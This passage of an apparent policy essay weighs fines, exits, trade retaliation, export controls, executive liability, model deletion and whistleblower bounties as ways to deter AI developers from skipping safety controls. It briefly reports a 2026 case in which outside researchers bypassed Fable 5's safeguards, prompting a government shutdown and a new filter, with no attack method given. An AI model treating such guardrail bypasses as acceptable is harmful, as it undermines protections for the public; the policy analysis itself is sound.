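Such withdrawals are usually partial and sometimes temporary. *No More EU Fines for Big Tech* (Loeber, 2024) said that Apple would not bring an earlier set of AI features to the EU, but Apple released them there the following spring. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports no timeline for the newer features. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but took it back within days.

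Apple withheld its features because of the burden of obeying the rule, and a larger fine would not have changed that burden. Withholding a model from Europe can also leave much of the danger in place. If the model helps people make biological weapons, someone elsewhere can still use it to start an epidemic that reaches Europe.

Moving its headquarters out of California would not exempt an AI developer from SB 53, so a threat to leave is weaker than it sounds. In 2024 OpenAI warned that an earlier bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any covered developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. To escape such a law, a company would probably have to give up its customers in California, which has 39 million people and one of the largest economies in the world.

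Moving would also disrupt a company's business. Many AI researchers live around San Francisco, and those who did not want to move could work for a rival, since California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Data centres can take years to build and connect to enough electricity, but they are less of an obstacle to moving than staff are, because developers already put many of them far from their headquarters. Business customers may be the hardest to replace, since a company that has built its software around one model may not return after being cut off.

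### The pull of a large market

A large market can spread its rules beyond its borders, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company that sells in the EU has to meet EU standards, and if making a separate version for other markets costs too much, it applies those standards worldwide. Other governments may also copy the rules. ITIF's *The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem* names India, Brazil and South Korea as countries that have followed the EU's approach, including fines based on worldwide revenue.

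The effect is weaker when a company can easily divide its product by region, as Apple did when it switched off features only on European iPhones. Safety testing is harder to divide. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so a test it runs for the Commission is just as useful elsewhere. But it could still apply stronger filters in Europe than elsewhere.

### When leaving pays

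The earlier formula, which compares the gain from a breach, g, with the expected penalty, p × F, can also take account of exit. A developer that leaves the jurisdiction avoids the penalty but loses V, the future profit it would have earned there, and pays M, the cost of moving. It will therefore obey only if

g ≤ p × F and g ≤ V + M

A developer determined to break the rule will leave once the expected penalty exceeds V + M. Raising the penalty further has no additional effect.

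Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by skipping a safety control on a model that it sells worldwide. A small country sets the penalty at $2 billion, which at a 1-in-10 chance of punishment should be just enough to deter the developer. But the country's market is worth only $50 million to the developer, and moving would cost another $10 million. By leaving, the developer loses $60 million and keeps the $200 million, so it comes out $140 million ahead whether the penalty is $2 billion or $20 billion.

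The EU can threaten much more. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might earn a quarter of it in the EU and keep a fifth of that quarter as profit. Five years of EU profit would then be worth $5 billion, ignoring discounting, and an expected penalty could approach that sum before the developer preferred to leave. But Article 101 caps the fine for such a developer at $600 million, far below that sum. Even losing the full $5 billion would not outweigh the $100 billion that a shortcut was worth in the earlier race example.

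V is hard to estimate even for a company with published accounts. Loeber suggests that the EU may provide only 7 percent of Apple's revenue, while PhoneArena gives almost 27 percent for Europe. The 7 percent probably comes from a statement about Apple's App Store alone, and Apple's "Europe" includes many countries outside the EU. If Apple earned the same profit margin everywhere, the Digital Markets Act's maximum fine of 10 percent of worldwide revenue would cost it about five years of EU profit using the 7 percent figure, and less than a year and a half using the 27 percent figure. Apple's 2025 fine of €500 million was far below the maximum.

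A frontier developer that is still losing money may value a market mostly for what it expects to earn there later. That makes V larger than the developer's current accounts suggest, but also easier to dispute.

Governments also lose when a company leaves. Loeber argues that Europeans depend so heavily on American technology that the companies have the stronger position. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in 2021 and restored it when the government agreed to amend a law that would have made the company pay publishers. Forcing out an AI developer becomes riskier for a country as its hospitals and businesses rely more on that developer's models.

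### Enlisting a government

A company can also stay in a market and ask its own government to deter regulators there from imposing the fine. The EU's recent fines on X and Google illustrate this.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about who had been verified, that its advertising was not transparent enough, and that it had kept researchers from public data. X appealed in February 2026. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal, though the EU's General Court must first decide whether the United States has enough of a legal interest to do so, according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*.

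Meanwhile, X was changing its conduct. In July the Commission accepted measures X had proposed to remedy the infringements, and called them an important step in the right direction (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)). American support has therefore not led X to ignore the law, though it may still spare the company the fine.

Google received a larger fine. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined it €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers, both under the Digital Markets Act. Google had 60 days to comply or risk the same kind of daily penalties that Apple had faced (Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026)). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, those penalties could reach around $55 million a day. The €890 million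 total was less than three days of Alphabet's 2025 profit.

Google said it would appeal, according to Outlook India's *Power Play*. An appeal could take years, since the EU's highest court upheld a 2018 fine on Google, reduced to €4.125 billion, only in July 2026. But Google had begun testing changes to its search results before the July fine, and the Commission described them as "substantial progress" (IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026)).

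The day after the fine, President Trump announced an investigation of the EU under Section 301, a trade law that lets the United States impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). According to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), he threatened tariffs unless the EU reversed its penalties, and he said Europe had taken more than $18 billion from Google and $15 billion from Apple. Most of the Apple figure appears to be back taxes Apple owed Ireland. The investigation had apparently not formally begun by late November, when Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still calling for it.

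A threat can affect a regulator's decision even if it is never carried out. The EU exports roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra tariff of one percent would raise about €5 billion a year, more than five times the fine on Google. American buyers would bear part of that cost, but European exporters, who had nothing to do with Google's search results, would also suffer.

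The same government can help a developer at home. In July the Justice Department moved to intervene in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi for Musk's xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups allege that xAI is running dozens of turbines without the permit required by the Clean Air Act.

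### Are the European fines fair?

ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects to fines based on worldwide revenue because they punish a company for business unrelated to the violation. Meta's €1.2 billion privacy fine in 2023 was 1.1 percent of the company's worldwide revenue but, by ITIF's calculation, 5.3 percent of its EU revenue. Loeber adds that if one jurisdiction can fine a company based on its worldwide sales, every other jurisdiction can do the same, and the total could become enormous.

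The economic model gives some support to both sides. If a company gains only from European customers by breaking a European rule, its European revenue reflects that gain better than its worldwide revenue does. But a developer that skips a safety control on a frontier model can gain wherever it sells the model, and the harm can occur anywhere. A fine based on worldwide revenue therefore makes more sense for AI safety than for a dispute about European app stores.

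Critics also suspect that the EU wants the money. Townhall quotes France's Europe minister calling the proceeds of one Google fine "a new revenue stream". A government that relies on such income has less reason to want violations to stop. The charge that Europe targets Americans is weaker, because the Irish data-protection regulator has also fined Chinese-owned TikTok €345 million and €530 million. Lee reports in *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine* that the Commission says its laws do not target any nationality.

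Bruegel's *Geopolitics and fines for breaches of the EU’s Digital Markets Act* (2025) argues that American pressure is a reason for the EU to raise its fines. It assumes that Trump would object to a €300 million fine about as much as to a €2 billion one, so a smaller fine would weaken deterrence without preventing retaliation. If the Commission tried to avoid trouble by investigating less, the chance of a penalty would fall and fines would have to rise to compensate. The response to X's fine supports the assumption that size matters little to Trump's government. The fine was only €120 million, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on all American technology platforms. Even so, Trump's list of fines in the billions suggests that size matters to him too, and a very large fine might lead to much higher tariffs on the EU.

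The AI Act could be the next test. Before the Commission gained its power to fine AI developers in August, researchers and campaigners, including SaferAI, urged it to use that power with confidence. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If developers conclude that fear of tariffs will stop the Commission from fining them, p will fall even though the law has not changed.

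### States and the developers they protect

A private developer can be almost as hard to punish as a foreign government if it keeps its people and assets in a country that protects it. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

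Such an order can restrict an app or a website, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A penalty therefore has to influence the developer before release, but a foreign company with nothing to lose in Europe has little reason to care. Regulators could instead penalize the cloud companies and websites that host the model, since many of them have European assets. This would at least make the model harder to find.

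The United States has tried to limit foreign developers by controlling what they need to build their models. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Anyone who wilfully breaks these export controls can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined $1 million per violation. The civil penalty can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

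Prosecutors have used the criminal penalties. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share of the revenue. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them.

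Many chips still get past export controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them to China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025. Because the first estimate is so wide, p, the probability of being caught, is also very uncertain.

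The civil penalty alone would deter smugglers only if they had a high chance of being caught. A smuggler who buys chips for $10 million and sells them for $15 million gains $5 million and faces a maximum fine of $20 million. The government would have to catch one smuggler in four and fine them the full amount to make the trade unprofitable. The risk of prison strengthens the threat for smugglers in the United States, but their customers in China face almost no risk of either penalty.

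### Closing the exits

Countries can make exit less attractive by acting together. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion to its owners, and the coalition's markets account for 90 percent of that value. Leaving them would cost the developer $450 billion, so it would no longer leave to protect a $100 billion gain from breaking the rules. The coalition would still have to catch violations often enough to deter them. Even a penalty that took the whole $500 billion would need a more than 20 percent chance of being imposed to outweigh the gain.

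Countries have coordinated penalties before. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery cases in France, Britain and the United States, under agreements that prosecutors in the three countries negotiated together. But all three countries wanted the case to succeed. A country that hosts a leading AI developer may prefer to protect it, and a country without one may offer developers a refuge to attract jobs and tax revenue.

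The global minimum tax was designed to deal with such refuges. If one country taxes a multinational too lightly, other participating countries can collect the difference, so the company gains little by moving profits there. A similar agreement on AI could let members collect a penalty that a developer's home country refused to impose. But pressure from a powerful country can weaken such an agreement. After the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt American multinationals from the minimum tax's main provisions.

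Restricting access to chips and cloud computing can put pressure on companies that no court can fine. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines used to produce them. A few governments could therefore deny new chips to a developer that refused to follow safety rules. Cloud providers, which usually know who their customers are, could also stop renting computing power to it. American export controls traditionally covered shipping a chip abroad but not renting it over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access as well.

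The threat of cutting off a developer's chip supply weakens as the developer accumulates chips, since those it already owns will keep working. China is also building its own chips. A government that can cut a company off from computing power could also use that ability to favour its own country's developers, which would give other countries another reason to escape the system.

Treaties can also require governments to punish violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalize prohibited activities, including those their own citizens commit abroad. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention also forbids prosecutors to consider national economic interests or relations with another country. An AI treaty with that clause would make it unlawful to spare a developer because it was a national champion or because its government had threatened tariffs. But Transparency International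 found in 2022 that only the United States and Switzerland were actively enforcing the bribery convention, and Trump paused American enforcement for several months in 2025. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires remedies and oversight but sets no penalties for developers.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies and countries alike can slow their own pace but not anyone else's. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. As a precedent for rivals checking each other, the paper cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The treaty contained no fines. Each government complied because it wanted the other to comply too. The United States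 withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty.

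## Sanctions other than fines, and ways to raise the chance of detection

Companies that can absorb, contest or avoid a fine may still fear other sanctions, such as prison for an executive or being forced to withdraw a model. These sanctions also depend on someone discovering the breach, so better detection may deter more than a new punishment would.

### Punishing executives

A fine on the company may not deter the executive in the earlier example, who has a $5 million bonus at stake. If her chance of punishment is 1 in 10, a personal fine would have to be $50 million to deter her, which is more than most executives could pay. A ten-year ban from an industry that pays her $5 million a year would cost her about as much, and prison might frighten her more than either.

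Under the American responsible-officer doctrine, courts can convict senior managers of certain offences by their company even if they neither took part nor knew. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), which left a defence for officers who had no power to prevent the violation. John Park, who ran a supermarket chain, was fined $250 over rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Later courts have been harsher, and in 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg producer to three months in prison after the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. But the doctrine applies only if a statute makes the company's conduct a crime, so it doesn't cover breaches of California's SB 53, which are only civil violations.

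British banking rules assign responsibility in advance. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that TSB properly checked a supplier's assurances that it was ready. An AI executive who approved a release based on a test report nobody had examined would be in a similar position. This approach could also help against capture, because a regulator could hold a named manager responsible for a safety committee's independence without proving who had undermined it.

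Britain's Online Safety Act uses personal liability more narrowly, to make companies answer questions. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its reply to an information request. That manager commits a crime if the company fails to comply and he or she did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The worst cases, such as destroying evidence, carry up to two years in prison. The threat is weak against a foreign executive who stays out of Britain. Most of the Volkswagen managers charged in America avoided prison there by staying in Germany.

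### Proposals for AI offences

Slabe proposes a new crime for companies, modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. They would not need to prove that the AI system, or anyone at the company, had a guilty mind. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

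The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it, as the law already does with employees' conduct. Slabe objects that this ignores how good the company's safeguards were. The approach would also require a court to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, and proving this might be expensive.

Requiring the company to prove that it took care is sensible because the company has the evidence. It is also the most contentious part of the proposal, since the state normally has to prove guilt. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, under which even a careful developer could be convicted, because it would weaken the moral force of a conviction and discourage useful work. He expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change industry practice. The offence would not cover a developer that skipped a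 test but caused no harm, and it would punish the company, so executives would not risk prison.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also proposes punishing users who knowingly bypass a model's guardrails. This would close a gap in American law, which rarely makes bypass a crime in itself, but it would also expose researchers to punishment unless there were an exception for good-faith testing.

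### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, makes ten claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT under existing law and names its chief executive, Sam Altman, in nine of them. It alleges that he personally chose which features went into production and that he pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. Proving the second allegation would show that an executive bypassed an organisational control.

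The suit is civil, so Altman does not face prison. Florida is seeking damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and reserves the right to ask for punitive damages. Under the Florida statute, a violation counts as wilful if the defendant should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive. That makes the case easier to win than one that requires proof of a deliberate lie.

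It may also make it easier for OpenAI to pay on Altman's behalf. OpenAI's main business is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware generally lets a company reimburse an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving its interests. An officer who should have known better may still have acted in good faith. Delaware also lets companies buy insurance for losses they are not allowed to reimburse, although such policies usually exclude deliberate fraud.

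These protections work well for the people who have them. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. Executives are more exposed than outside directors, but the same kinds of insurance cover them. The protections don't extend to prison sentences, and legislators can remove them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, and bans insurance against those fines.

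### Whether careful people would leave

Personal liability could drive out the people a developer most needs. Suppose a cautious safety chief thinks she has a 2 percent chance of going to prison for a disaster she could not have prevented. She may take a job elsewhere, and her replacement may believe the models are harmless. Frightened managers may also avoid putting their concerns in writing, which would make later breaches harder to prove.

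British banks can still recruit senior managers. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators involved, most firms surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour. Firms may have answered too favourably because their regulator was asking, and the survey could not count people who never applied for senior jobs.

A law can reduce the problem by punishing concealment more than failure. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach. He received probation. Executives can avoid this crime by telling the truth, even if they fail to stop a breach. A similar offence for AI executives would cover misreporting tests and hiding incidents, but not an honest decision to release a model that turned out to be dangerous.

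### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government removed two of the most capable AI models from the market within hours. The rules of the system it used were still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the system "de facto" licensing. It was also unclear which models the system covered.

On June 2 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release, and his order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 a week later. Amazon researchers then reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company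 reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), such letters are fairly routine for sales of chip technology to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

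Its legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreigners from every country. The export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if the technology itself is released. A user who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on enough of those answers. A legal-technology company sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

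The order was effective. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of serious bypasses. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on June 26, and both models were back on July 1, after 19 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

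Few fines could match this pressure. A developer whose model brings in $10 billion a year would lose about $520 million in sales over 19 days, and the government did not have to win a case first. On June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, and received approval for a broad release in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes OpenAI's compliance to what had happened to Anthropic. That is probably right, though OpenAI was already working with the government and might have agreed anyway.

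The order had a serious flaw as a deterrent, however, because developers could not tell how to avoid the same treatment. Outsiders had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and nobody had publicly accused Anthropic of skipping a control. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that less restricted models from other companies could do the same things, and that probably no one could make a model perfectly resistant to bypass. If any weakness can lead to a shutdown, developers have less reason to build strong safeguards and more reason to discourage outsiders from testing them. A White House official told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us", which suggests that the company's attitude mattered as well as the model's risk.

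Secret criteria also make abuse hard to detect. Some observers suspected retaliation because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the concern about Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same power to favour a company his family had invested in, or to give one party early access to a model before an election. European lawmakers called the power a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI. If Europe gets it, the threat of cutting off American models will be less effective there.

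The Atlantic Council would keep the power but require public criteria and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The Council also warns that companies may stop sharing test results if sharing them can trigger a shutdown. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is fair and transparent.

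None of this would help with open-weight models, because developers lose control of them once they publish the weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### Taking the profit, the model or the shares

Disgorgement spares a regulator from guessing the right fine, but on its own it deters little when most breaches go unpunished. Courts also have to work out the profit, which will be hard both in Florida's suit and in the one California filed against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the use of disgorgement by ruling, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that one of the Federal Trade Commission's main powers to sue did not let it recover money.

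The Commission can also take away a company's gain by making it delete the model. In 2021 the Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from its customers' images and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. No one has to calculate a profit to order deletion, and a company cannot treat the order as a fee for keeping the product.

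Neither company made anything like a frontier model. Suppose a developer would lose $3 billion in future profit if it had to delete a model. At a 1-in-10 chance of punishment, the expected loss is $300 million, enough to deter a breach worth $200 million. If the model would soon be obsolete and had only $1 billion left to earn, the expected loss would be $100 million, too little to deter the same breach. Deletion also makes most sense when the company built the model unlawfully. If a developer skipped a safety test, withdrawing the model until it passes would protect the public equally well without destroying a useful model. Even after deletion, the company may keep what it learned and any smaller models it trained on the deleted model's answers.

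The law professor John Coffee proposed fines paid in shares in a 1981 article, *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. The company would issue new shares to a fund for victims, which would dilute existing owners without using the cash that pays for wages or safety work. This suits AI developers whose value lies mostly in future profits. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion, and a company worth that much could pay a $2 billion penalty with about 0.24 percent of its shares. The same method would work for a start-up with a high valuation but little revenue, for which a fine based on turnover would be small.

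A private settlement has tested part of the idea. Clearview AI, the facial-recognition company that resisted European fines, could not afford a large cash payment to Americans who had sued it over privacy. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23 percent stake, worth an estimated $52 million. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected, partly because the victims would profit if the company continued the business they had complained about. A government that held shares in a frontier developer would have the same conflict of interest, and might regulate the company less strictly. Giving the fund non-voting shares that it had to sell within a year would reduce this conflict, though shares in a private company can be hard to value and sell.

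### What better detection is worth

For a breach worth $200 million, raising the probability of punishment from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the fine needed to deter it from $2 billion to $400 million. The EU's existing cap of $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would then be enough. In California, fines would still reach $400 million only after 400 separate violations.

Raising p helps most when p is low. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the necessary fine by $1 billion, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by only $100 million. But if the later steps, from bringing a case to surviving an appeal, stay as uncertain as in the original example, p would be only about 0.25 even if the regulator detected every breach, and the fine would have to be about $800 million. Insiders are so valuable because the emails and test logs they supply can improve the chances at every step.

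### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. By late 2024 it had awarded more than $2 billion. The US tax authority, the IRS, pays 15 to 30 percent in large cases. In 2012 it gave $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had revealed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans hide money. He had served time in prison for his own part in the scheme. Tax awards often take a decade to arrive, which makes them less attractive to someone who has just lost a job.

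Rewards for whistleblowers seem to help expose more fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, but only 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

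There is also evidence that whistleblowing deters misconduct. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards by the SEC programme with companies already exposed to similar rewards under state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12 to 22 percent. Jaron Wilde found in 2017 that companies avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years after an employee reported them.

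A similar programme would be nearly useless under California's current penalties. The maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 would not meet the SEC's threshold, and even a 30 percent reward would be $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. A 10 percent reward from a $400 million fine would be $40 million. Large fines can therefore raise the chance of detection, p, by giving insiders a reason to report violations, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

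Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation matters as well as paying them. Employees of AI developers often own shares, but a fine would barely reduce the value of those shares. If a company worth $500 billion pays $400 million, an employee with $10 million in shares loses about $8,000. Losing their job, and perhaps the chance of another in a small industry, would cost them far more. British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 in 2018 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

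The EU's AI Office has a reporting tool for people with inside knowledge of general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, insiders can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, which is not anonymous. The AI Office pays no reward. Anonymity may also protect insiders little in practice, because a company could guess who reported a skipped test if only six people knew about it.

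Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than half of them. An AI regulator with a small staff could struggle to find the important reports. Developers also worry about trade secrets leaking, although a law can limit that risk by protecting only reports to regulators.

### Fine-insured bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system, later called fine-insured bounties, in which anyone could act as a private bounty hunter and earn money by detecting and prosecuting offences. Offenders would pay fines, and everyone would have to carry enough insurance to cover those fines. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* uses the earlier harm-based formula, h/p, and adds the cost of enforcement. If skipping a control causes $500 million of expected harm and p is 0.5, the fine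 is $1 billion plus that cost.

If this scheme were applied to AI, an employee who proved that a developer had skipped a required test could collect a bounty, and the developer's insurer would pay the fine. The insurer would have the same reasons to check the developer's work as under compulsory insurance. Hanson would let the insurer and its client agree on how closely the insurer watches and what happens after a violation. In contrast, the British approach to managers bans insurance so that the person at fault bears the penalty.

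No country uses the full system, but parts of it exist. New York City gives people who report illegally idling trucks a share of the fine. England relied heavily on private prosecutors for centuries and paid rewards for convictions, with mixed results. In the 1750s, a gang of London thief-takers was caught framing innocent men for robbery to collect the rewards.

Bounty hunters might also sell their silence. If the bounty is $200 million and the fine is $1 billion, the insurer and the hunter both do better by privately agreeing on $500 million, and the regulator never learns of the breach. Raising the bounty to equal the fine means no private deal can benefit both, but it also increases the reward for inventing evidence. *Extinction Bounties*, an anonymous website that promotes using these bounties against dangerous AI, acknowledges the risks of collusion, false tips and discouraging legitimate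 work.

The limits of insurance apply here too, including Trout's ceiling of about $20 billion and the usual exclusion of deliberate wrongdoing. If insurers dropped that exclusion, the system might handle the $200 million breach, but not a breach committed for a gain so large that the fine would have to be $1 trillion.
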